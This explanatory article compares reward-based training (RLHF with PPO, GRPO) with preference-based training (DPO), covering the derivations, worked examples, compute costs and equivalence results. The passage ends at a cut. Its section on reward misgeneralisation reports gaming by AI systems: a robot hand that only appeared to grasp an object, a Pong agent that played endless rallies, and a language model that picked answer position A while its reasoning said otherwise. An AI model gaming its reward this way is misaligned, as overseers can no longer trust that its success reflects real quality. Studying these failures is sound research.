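# Reward-based and preference-based training compared on complex preferences, cost and reward misgeneralisation

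## What are reward-based and preference-based training?

Large language models first learn to predict text. Given the words so far, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the model until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. At this stage the model writes fluently but has no particular tendency to answer questions well, because the text it learned from contains good answers, bad answers and much that isn't an answer. Developers therefore add further stages of training, one of which uses judgements of which of two outputs is better.

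Two families of methods use such judgements to change the model. Reward-based methods score each output with an explicit reward function, then use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score, to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Preference-based methods update the model directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward function. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) call the families "reward-based" and "reward-free". Other writers call the preference-based family "direct alignment".

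Reward-based training in its present form goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained Atari players and simulated robots from people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. They asked for comparisons because people gave these far more consistently than they gave absolute scores. One simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour, although nobody had written a formula for a good backflip. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the approach to the language model GPT-3. Labellers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This procedure of training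 a reward model and then using it for reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows how to leave out both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Its method, DPO, is the best-known preference-based method.

### One comparison

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on the answers of many language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, Flan-T5-XXL, a Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person judging the answers preferred GPT-4's.

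The comparison is stored in the training data as a triple of the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ (w for "winning") and the other answer $y_l$. The triple doesn't include how much better the preferred answer was, or why. The person may have chosen it for the right name, for the advice to check, or just because it was fuller, and the triple fits all three explanations equally well.

Both methods usually start from the same model, a pretrained model that developers have trained further to imitate good answers. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning, and Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for it. The resulting model is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In reinforcement learning, "policy" means the model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over responses, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$.

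### The reward-based route

RLHF turns the comparison into a score before it touches the policy. Developers copy the fine-tuned model, remove the final layer that outputs token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number, $r(x, y)$. This network is the reward model. Training it takes some assumption about how scores relate to choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

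$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 1 point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding five points to both answers' scores doesn't change these chances, and comparisons can't determine the absolute level of a score.

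Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For each triple the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

and a training step on the South African example raises the score of the Ramaphosa answer relative to the Zuma answer. The probabilistic form leaves room for disagreement, which is common. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To get more out of each labeller, they showed between four and nine responses to a prompt at once and asked for a ranking, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Christiano and colleagues made a further allowance for error: they assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random.

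With the reward model in hand, the second stage changes the policy. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's own responses. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's responses, and is zero when the two policies are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and that without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

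Ordinary gradient descent can't maximise this expression directly, because producing text involves a discrete choice at every token. Reinforcement learning gets round the problem by sampling responses and making the better ones more likely. The algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. In language model training, one round of it goes like this:

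1. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished response, and the KL penalty comes off the reward token by token.
3. Another network, the value network, estimates at each token how much reward to expect from there on. Rewards above that expectation give the token a positive "advantage", and rewards below it a negative one.
4. PPO raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones, in several passes over the batch. The value network learns from the same batch to make better estimates.
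5. The updated policy writes a fresh batch, and the cycle repeats.

PPO also limits the size of each update. It removes any incentive to push the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when the batch was sampled outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If a good token had a probability of 0.10, PPO gives no further credit in that round for raising it above 0.12. Schulman and colleagues tested this "clipping" on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with the band at 0.8 to 1.2. With neither clipping nor a penalty, it was −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task.

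Clipping compares the policy with a recent version of itself, so many small updates can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy.

Ouyang and colleagues ran the PPO stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, because the reward model, already trained on human judgements, can score responses that no person has read. This is the main advantage of a separate reward model, but it also allows errors in.

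Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a simplification of PPO that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It drops the value network, which is typically about as large as the policy itself and is hard to train accurately when the reward arrives only at the last token. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 of them in DeepSeek's experiments) and compares each with the group. The advantage of response $i$ is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

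$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four attempts at a maths problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. When all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes only through the KL term. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes one remedy, a buffer that collects samples with non-zero advantages until there are enough for an update. GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the training loss, which keeps the advantage calculation simple.

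### The preference-based route

DPO starts from the same objective, expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, and uses algebra to avoid reinforcement learning. The derivation takes three steps.

**Find the best policy.** For any reward function $r$, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

This is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. The normalising term $Z(x)$ is the sum of those products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging shows that, for a given prompt, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The policy appears only in the KL term, which is never negative and reaches zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. However, nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because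 the sum runs over every text the model could write.

**Solve for the reward.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The usual question is which policy suits a given reward. This equation answers the reverse question: which reward would make a given policy optimal.

**Put it into the Bradley-Terry model.** That model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the response, so it is the same for both answers and cancels. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the policy in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\rho(y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which tells how many times as likely a response is now as under the reference policy. The loss for one comparison is then

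$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with log-ratios of probabilities in place of the scores. Training on the South African example needs four probabilities, one for each of the two answers under the current policy and under the reference policy. One gradient step makes the Ramaphosa answer more likely relative to the Zuma answer. The model generates no text during training. The loss has no separate KL term because, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the constraint enters through the reference policy's probabilities.

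The size of each step depends on how wrong the policy is. The gradient is close to zero if the policy already strongly favours the preferred answer, and large if it ranks the pair the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

In Rafailov and colleagues' derivation, the pairs of answers being compared come from the reference policy. In practice, people often reuse public datasets of answers from some other model. Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning the reference policy on the preferred answers in that case, so that it at least resembles the model that produced the data.

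DPO has many variants, most of which change one part of the method. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists several: IPO replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers, KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, and SimPO removes the reference policy.

### The same example by both routes

A case with only two possible answers shows how reward-based and preference-based training can reach the same result. Suppose the better answer has a true score of 1 and the other a score of 0, and the reference policy gives each answer half the time. If many people compare the two and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, 73% of them pick the better answer.

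In the reward-based route with $\beta = 1$, fitting the reward model to the 73% to 27% preference split produces a gap of 1 between the two answers' scores, taken here as 1 and 0. The policy is then trained to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for divergence. If it stays at one half each, its average reward is 0.5 and the penalty is zero. If it always gives the better answer, its reward is 1 and the penalty is 0.69, which leaves 0.31. The best compromise multiplies the two halves by $e^1$ and $e^0$ and rescales them to probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. The average reward is then 0.73 and the penalty is 0.11, which leaves 0.62.

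DPO never computes those scores. Its loss is lowest when the policy's log-ratios predict the 73% correctly, which requires $\beta \log(\pi_1/\pi_2) = 1$, where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the probabilities of the better and the worse answer. (The reference probabilities are equal, so they drop out.) With $\beta = 1$, the better answer must be $e \approx 2.72$ times as likely as the other, so the probabilities are again 0.73 and 0.27. Training stops there because the gradients cancel. The 73% of comparisons that favour the better answer each have a weight of 0.27, and the 27% that favour the other each have a weight of 0.73 in the opposite direction.

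If the weight on the penalty for moving away from the reference policy is halved, to $\beta = 0.5$, the reward-based optimum multiplies the two reference probabilities of one half by $e^2$ and $e^0$. DPO's condition becomes $\log(\pi_1/\pi_2) = 2$. Both give a ratio of about 7.39, or probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12, so the policy now gives the better answer more often than people chose it. Neither method is designed to reproduce how often people pick each answer; the two match at $\beta = 1$ because the reference policy gives both answers equal probability.

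The two methods agree exactly here because the example is ideal, with unlimited comparisons, people whose choices fit the assumed model, and training that reaches the optimum under both methods.

### Why the names mislead

"Preference-based" sounds like a description of the data, but RLHF learns from preferences too, and both pipelines above began with the same triple. "Reward-free" is no better. The quantity inside DPO's loss,

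$$\hat r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

is a score for a response, and Rafailov and colleagues call it the implicit reward. In the two-answer example with $\beta = 1$ it comes to about 0.38 for the better answer and −0.62 for the other. The gap is 1, just as in the true scores. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can express any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model, up to a shift that is the same for every response to a prompt. The subtitle of their paper is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

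The two families differ in whether the reward exists as a function separate from the policy. Two other differences often accompany this one and are mistaken for it: whether the model trains on its own fresh outputs (online training) or on a fixed set of responses (offline training), and where the feedback comes from.

Reward-based training optimises an explicit score, which need not come from human preferences or a learned reward model. For some tasks, a program can provide a verifiable reward by running unit tests on code or comparing a final answer with a known one. Xu and colleagues note that where such a ground-truth reward exists, the reward model is unnecessary and the reward goes straight into the objective. Preference-based training can also use feedback that doesn't come from people. In one of their DPO experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to decide which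 of two film reviews was preferred. *DeepSeekMath* lists a form of DPO that sorts responses into winners and losers by whether their answers are correct.

Online or iterative DPO falls between the two classic forms. It repeatedly samples new responses from the current policy, gets comparisons of them from people or a reward model, and runs DPO on the new pairs.

| Method | Separate reward function | Trains on its own fresh outputs | Usual source of feedback |
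|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Yes, learned | Yes | People's comparisons, by way of the reward model |
| PPO or GRPO with verifiable rewards | Yes, programmed | Yes | Tests or known answers |
| DPO | No, only implicit | No | A fixed set of comparisons |
| Online or iterative DPO | Only if a reward model labels the new pairs | Yes, in rounds | People or a reward model |

### Reward misgeneralisation and its near relations

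The preferred answer about South Africa was both correct and longer than the other. A reward model trained on many such pairs can predict people's choices quite well by counting words. Reward misgeneralisation is this kind of failure, in which a learned reward fits its training comparisons but gives wrong scores to other outputs. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) stress in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it can happen "even from correctly-labeled training data", because many different reward functions fit the same comparisons.

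In one set of Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher game score, so no label was wrong. They collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. On Pong, the table-tennis game, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win any, and played endless identical rallies. They explained that an agent visits different situations as it improves, so a reward fitted to early play captured only part of the true one.

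The same drift occurs in language models. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the reward model learns from the outputs of the reference policy but then scores a policy that moves further and further away from it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, measures the effect as a "reward-model generalization gap", which is the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on the responses that people compared and on the responses of the optimised policy. If training continues after the learned reward stops tracking quality, the score keeps rising while the true quality falls, which is called overoptimisation.

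Mislabelled data can produce similar behaviour for a different reason. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The people judging it saw only flat images, and the hand learned to move between the object and the viewer so that it appeared to be grasping it. The reward model may have generalised well from mistaken judgements, and more judgements from the same camera angle would not have helped.

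Misspecification is a flaw in the form of the reward model. Suppose 60% of users want short answers and 40% want long ones, and nothing in the prompt tells them apart. A reward model that gives each answer a single score has to favour one group. Every label accurately records what someone wanted, but a million more labels wouldn't fix this, because a single score per answer can't represent what both groups want. Casper and colleagues consider this a fundamental limit of RLHF as usually practised.

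Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Xu and colleagues use "misspecification" for a reward model that overrates responses unlike its training data, which is misgeneralisation by the definitions above. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) also uses "misspecification" for a reward that mixes true quality with a spurious feature, meaning a feature that earns reward in the preference data but has no real connection to quality in use.

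The policy can also misgeneralise when the reward is correct. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment designed to produce this, using a biased training set of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always option A. Rewarding A was therefore correct every time, but the language model learned to pick the position and not the answer. The experiment also measured how often the model's written reasoning supported the correct answer while its final choice was still A. A better reward model could not have prevented the model from learning the position, since the reward contained no error; the training set needed questions with right answers in other positions.

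## What does each method cost?

RLHF with PPO needs four networks during training: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value network. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski et al., 2025) describes this as highly resource-intensive and presents DPO as the less demanding alternative. But for models that write long answers, generating text during PPO and GRPO training uses far more resources than the extra networks do.

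### Memory and computation

A network in training takes much more memory than a frozen one. In a common set-up, each frozen parameter takes 2 bytes and each parameter in training takes about 16. Those 16 bytes hold the parameter, a more precise copy of it, its gradient, and two running averages that the optimiser keeps. A policy with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 112 GB in training, while a frozen copy needs 14 GB. Nvidia's H100, the GPU used for most of the figures below, has 80 GB.

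| Method | Networks in training | Frozen networks | Memory for a 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a learned reward | Policy, value network | Reference policy, reward model | 252 GB |
| GRPO with a learned reward | Policy | Reference policy, reward model | 140 GB |
| GRPO with a verifiable reward | Policy | Reference policy | 126 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference policy | 126 GB |
| DPO with stored reference probabilities | Policy | None | 112 GB |

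These totals assume that every network is as large as the policy, but reward models can be smaller. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies with up to 175 billion. The totals also exclude memory for intermediate results and, for PPO and GRPO, the extra copy of the policy that often generates the responses.

Most of the saving comes from dropping the value network, because it is the only network besides the policy being trained. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so a developer can also run the reference policy over them once, store the log-probabilities, and unload the network before training. That doesn't work for PPO or GRPO, because the policy writes new answers during training. Some GRPO recipes remove the reference policy by dropping the KL penalty. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did this in *Olmo 3*, for a family of open language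 models from the Allen Institute for AI, and found that it caused neither overoptimisation nor instability.

As a rough measure of computation, let one unit be the work of running one answer forward through a network. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about two more. DPO runs both answers of a pair forward and backward through the policy (6 units) and forward through the reference policy (2 units), so a comparison takes 8 units. GRPO with a verifiable reward takes about 5 units per response: one to write it, one for the reference policy, and three to train on it. A group of 8 responses to one prompt therefore takes 40 units, and one of DeepSeek's groups of 64 takes 320. PPO takes at least 9 units per response because it adds a forward pass through the reward model and a full training pass through the value network.

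This count understates how long generation takes. A GPU can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel, but when the model is writing, each token depends on the ones before it. The GPU therefore has to run the whole network again for every token, reading all the weights from memory each time. Generating many responses at once lets them share each read of the weights, but a long response still takes thousands of steps in sequence.

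### What Olmo 3 spent

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports GPU-hours for each training stage of Olmo 3. The models come in two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters, each with a Think version that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers and an Instruct version that answers directly. Every version went through DPO and then reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO.

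| Model | DPO | Reinforcement learning: generating text | Reinforcement learning: training | Reinforcement learning as a multiple of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B Think | 661 | 68,500 | 27,400 | 145 |
| 32B Instruct | 775 | 2,853 | 2,853 | 7 |
| 7B Think | 286 | 4,880 | 4,880 | 34 |
| 7B Instruct | 225 | 3,305 | 472 | 17 |

The final DPO run for 32B Think cost about $1,300 and the reinforcement learning cost about $190,000, at the price of $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues use.

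DPO cost about the same for both 32B models, while reinforcement learning cost 17 times as much for Think as for Instruct. Think's responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens during training, with a limit of 32,768, and its run had more steps. In total, the training GPUs processed about 18.7 billion tokens for 32B Think and 564 million for 32B Instruct.

Much of this compute goes to generating text, as a comparison with supervised fine-tuning of the same 32B model shows. One fine-tuning run processed about 22.1 billion tokens of existing reasoning text in about 9,000 GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning trained on slightly fewer tokens but took more than ten times as many GPU-hours, because the model had to write the text first.

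Generation also held up the GPUs that did the training. The 32B Think run had 2.5 generating GPUs for every training GPU, yet Morrison and colleagues found that the training GPUs spent about 75% of their time waiting for responses, or roughly 20,000 of the 27,400 training hours. The power readings are consistent with this, at about 600 watts for a generating GPU and 130 to 220 for a training one. The training GPUs had to wait for the slowest responses, because a few chains of reasoning run close to the token limit while most finish much earlier. The team's system already started a new response as soon as an old one finished, which avoided an estimated 54% loss, and updated the generating GPUs' weights without stopping them. Adding more generating GPUs doesn't fully solve the problem, because it does little to speed up a single long response.

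The total for 32B Think may be too low. Ettinger and colleagues report that, after the first release, they continued the best reinforcement learning run for 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. That extension alone took about 113,000 GPU-hours, more than the 95,900 in Morrison and colleagues' breakdown, so the breakdown either omits part of the extension or is based on a different way of counting hours.

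The multiple of 145 compares what one team thought was worth spending on each stage. It doesn't measure how much more reinforcement learning needs to reach the same quality, because the two stages used different data and reinforcement learning started from the DPO-trained model. The team kept reinforcement learning running because scores on reasoning and instruction following were still improving.

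Most of the rewards for Olmo 3 came from checks on maths answers, code and explicit instructions, so this is also not a test of DPO against a reward model trained on people's comparisons. About a fifth of the Think prompts were general chat, and another language model, Qwen3 32B, scored the responses to those. A learned reward model would have added compute for its own training and for one forward pass per response, which is small next to generating 10,000 tokens. For ordinary RLHF on chat answers, the Instruct models, with multiples of 7 and 17, are probably the better guide.

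### Tuning

Across all four Olmo 3 models, the final DPO runs took 1,947 of the 67,269 GPU-hours used for DPO. The other 97.1% went on development, which meant trying out data, settings and variants, and included runs that failed. A budget based only on the final runs would have been too small by a factor of about 35.

Reinforcement learning also used most of its compute for development, though a smaller share than DPO did. It took about 1.41 million GPU-hours in total, of which 91 to 93% was development. Its final runs used 59 times as many GPU-hours as DPO's, and the ratio falls to 21 when development is included. Even then, DPO accounts for less than 1% of the project's GPU-hours and reinforcement learning for 17%.

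Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) show in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* why DPO takes so many runs. They trained five sizes of Qwen3, an open model family, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For each size, they tried 10 to 18 combinations of $\beta$ and the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model. At 4 billion parameters, the model trained with the best combination scored 295 Elo points above the one trained with the worst, so it would win about 85% of direct comparisons judged by a language model. The worst combinations made the model worse than it was before DPO.

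They also tested several ways to avoid the search, and most of them failed:

- **Picking the lowest loss on held-out comparisons.** On average this landed about halfway between the best and worst combinations. For the smallest model it picked the very worst one on chat benchmarks.
- **Copying settings from a smaller model.** The best combination at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst of the nine shared combinations at 4 billion.
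- **Copying settings from another dataset.** At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best of the nine shared combinations on one preference dataset was the worst on the other.
- **Stopping runs early.** This did help. After about 30% of training, the ranking of the combinations was already close to the final one, and at 4 billion parameters the leader at that point went on to win. The early ranking was less reliable at 14 billion.

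Each combination had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance. At 14 billion parameters, 17 combinations took 2,809 GPU-hours to train and 614 to evaluate, a total of about 20 times the GPU-hours of an average training run.

Olmo's developers had a similar experience a generation earlier. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a search over five learning rates for DPO, and the OLMo 2 base model needed much higher rates than those in a recipe written for Llama 3.1.

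Reinforcement learning has more settings to tune, including the group size, the clipping band and the sampling temperature, and PPO is also sensitive to batch size. Ettinger and colleagues say they had to find good settings by experiment because the theory of reinforcement learning is less developed than that of other training stages.

### A closer comparison

Studies that measure PPO, GRPO and DPO with the same model, task and hardware are hard to find. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, 2026) comes closest, although it leaves out PPO. In its task, a model receives two accounts of the same event and must extract the passages that agree, the passages that conflict, and those that appear in only one account. Hossain and Karmaker trained four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with LoRA, which saves a lot of memory by freezing the original weights and training only small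 added matrices.

Supervised fine-tuning took about 11 hours and DPO took 32.6 hours, each for three passes over the data on one H100. GRPO took about 80 hours on two to four H100s, or 160 to 320 GPU-hours, which is 5 to 10 times as much as DPO.

These results are close to the rough count above. By that count, DPO should cost about 2.7 times as much as fine-tuning on one answer, and it actually cost 3 times as much. GRPO with 8 responses per prompt, as here, should cost at least 5 times as much as DPO. The responses were limited to 3,000 tokens, which helps explain why the gap between GRPO and DPO is much smaller than for Olmo 3 Think. The GRPO reward was again verifiable, since it measured how well the extracted passages matched the known answer. With a learned reward, GRPO would cost somewhat more, and PPO would cost more still because of its value network.

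Small models need less hardware for either method, but reinforcement learning still tends to need more than DPO. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), DPO on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model ran on 8 of Nvidia's older A100 GPUs, and reinforcement learning ran on 16. Of those 16, 4 generated text and 12 trained the model on it, whereas most of the GPUs for Olmo 3 32B Think generated text.

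### Labels, response pairs and engineering

Training GPU-hours don't include the cost of the data. Labels cost the same for RLHF and ordinary DPO when both start from the same human comparisons. Feng and colleagues point out that expert comparisons are expensive, and that developers often collect more partway through training as the policy changes.

PILAF is meant to make each preference label more informative by choosing better pairs of responses to compare. It samples some pairs entirely from the current policy. For others, it takes one response from a version of the policy moved further in the direction of training and the other from a version moved back towards the reference policy. In iterative DPO, this cut labelling and computing costs by more than 40%, though the experiment used a reward model in place of human labellers.

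That substitution also shows that a reward model, once trained, can be reused in any number of experiments, an advantage that the GPU-hours for a single run don't reflect. Feng and colleagues used an existing reward model to label new responses in all their runs. Preference datasets are reusable too. Mahadik and colleagues trained eight models on about 259,000 response pairs that the Olmo 3 team had published.

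DPO needs preference pairs even when people don't supply the preferences. For Olmo 3 Think, the team made 200,000 pairs by giving each prompt to two Qwen3 models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion, and treating the larger model's response as preferred. This removes the cost of human labelling but takes compute to generate the responses, which the 661 GPU-hours for DPO don't include. The team used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer to generate data for fine-tuning and DPO and to filter prompts for reinforcement learning. Morrison and colleagues don't split that figure by stage, and Frontier's AMD chips aren't directly comparable with H100s. So some of DPO's advantage comes from generating responses earlier and counting that compute elsewhere. Generating once still takes less compute, since the same pairs can be used for every tuning run, while reinforcement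 learning has to generate new responses each time.

Preference pairs can also take a lot of human work. Hossain and Karmaker already had correct answers for their extraction task, but DPO also needed wrong ones. They collected mistakes from a weaker model and sorted them into omissions, false additions and replacements. They also limited how far the number of extracted items could differ from the number in the correct answer, so that the policy couldn't learn to tell right answers from wrong ones by length. When the weaker model made no suitable mistake, they constructed one. GRPO needed only a program to score each response.

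Reinforcement learning takes much more engineering than DPO, which runs in an ordinary training loop. For reinforcement learning, the Olmo 3 team had to coordinate two groups of GPUs and correct for small differences between the probabilities that the generating and training software computed for the same text. It also had to run the model's code on a cloud service, because some tests needed more memory than its own machines had available. Improvements to this system made reinforcement learning about four times as fast, but the final 32B Think run still lost at least one of its roughly five days to stability problems.

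## When do the two methods produce the same model?

With two possible answers and unlimited comparisons, RLHF and DPO ended at the same probabilities. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that the two methods reach equally good policies whenever four assumptions hold:

- People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model for some true reward $r^*$.
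- There are unlimited comparisons, between pairs of responses sampled from the reference policy.
- Training reaches the exact optimum of each objective.
- The reward model can express the true reward, and the policy can express the best policy for that reward.

"Good" here means a high value, which is the average true reward minus the KL penalty.

With unlimited comparisons, the best-fitting reward model equals the true reward, apart from a constant shift for each prompt, so the second stage of RLHF maximises the true value and produces the best policy. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy's log-ratios correctly predict every choice probability. The best policy's log-ratios do this, so DPO produces the same policy.

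Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove a version that holds for any amount of data. Suppose the scores that the reward model can express are exactly the implicit rewards that the policy can express. Both methods then fit the same set of possible scores to the same comparisons with the same loss, so they find the same scores. Reinforcement learning only converts those scores into the policy that already had them as its implicit reward. (With a reference policy in the loss, the proof also assumes that the network can express DPO's optimum.)

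However, in the comparisons Swamy and colleagues review, methods that use a reward model and fresh samples usually beat offline DPO, so at least one of the assumptions must fail in practice.

### When a network is too limited

The fourth assumption is the easiest to break. A reward model much smaller than the policy, like the one Ouyang and colleagues used, may be too small to represent what the labellers want. A policy with most of its layers frozen can reach only some of the possible distributions over responses. Shi and colleagues analyse each case, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation.

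| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the best policy** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

A small version of their examples shows why. There are three possible responses with true rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It can make either the first or the second response more likely, but it can't raise both probabilities equally.

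DPO's training data contains all three pairs equally often. People split evenly between the first response and the second, which fits $\theta = 0$. They prefer the first to the third 73% of the time, which pushes $\theta$ up, and the second to the third 73% of the time, which pushes it down by the same amount. The policy stays at $\theta = 0$ and gives the bad response a third of the time, for an expected reward of 0.67. RLHF with the true reward and $\beta = 0.1$ moves to $\theta$ near 10 or −10, where the policy gives one of the good responses almost every time. Its expected reward is close to 1, and subtracting the KL penalty of 0.11 leaves a value of 0.89. The results differ because DPO's loss depends on predicting the choices in every pair, which this policy can't do at any $\theta$, while the RLHF objective depends only on the reward and the KL penalty.

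If instead the reward model can only give scores of the form $(\phi, -\phi, 0)$ and the policy can take any probabilities, the same cancellation leaves $\phi$ at 0. All three responses then get the same score, so moving away from the reference policy does not raise the RLHF objective. DPO splits its probability between the two good responses and reaches a value of 0.96.

If both networks have the same restriction, the methods again produce the same policy. If the restrictions differ, the outcome can depend on luck. In one of Shi and colleagues' constructions, the policy has the restriction above and the reward model can give only one set of scores, equivalent to 0.1, −0.1 and 0. These scores are wrong about the second response, but training on them with $\beta = 0.1$ still moves the policy to $\theta = 1$, where it gives a good response 76% of the time, while DPO remains at 67%.

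Each method finds the best available policy for its learned reward, which is the reward model's score in RLHF and the implicit reward in DPO. The better method is therefore the one whose learned reward leads to the better policy.

Collecting new samples during training changes some of these results. When both networks have the same restriction, online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO because its comparisons are updated as the policy changes. When only the policy is too limited, online DPO can still do worse than RLHF, even with the PILAF sampling scheme of Feng and colleagues. With no restrictions, online DPO with PILAF approximately maximises the value, but the approximation gets worse as the differences in reward grow.

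### The GPT-2 experiments

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, with prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of questions and answers about safety. An existing model that scores harmlessness served as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and limited the reward model by training only its last layer block and output layer.

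The results matched the theory. RLHF did better with the true reward and a half-frozen policy, and online DPO did better with a weak reward model and a fully trainable policy. When both the reward model and the policy were limited, RLHF did worse, which Shi and colleagues attribute to an overly weak reward model. When neither was limited, RLHF pulled ahead of online DPO as they scaled the rewards from 0.4 to 4.

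The experiments were small, with three random seeds and responses of at most 256 tokens. The "RLHF" runs replaced PPO with a regression loss on pairs of fresh samples, for stability. DPO was run online with exact preference probabilities from the true reward, so it had much better information than DPO trained on a fixed set of human choices. Shi and colleagues also didn't tune the settings extensively, and DPO's results depend heavily on them. The experiments support the direction of each prediction, but they are weak evidence of how large the differences would be in a modern model.

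### When the mix of comparisons decides the result

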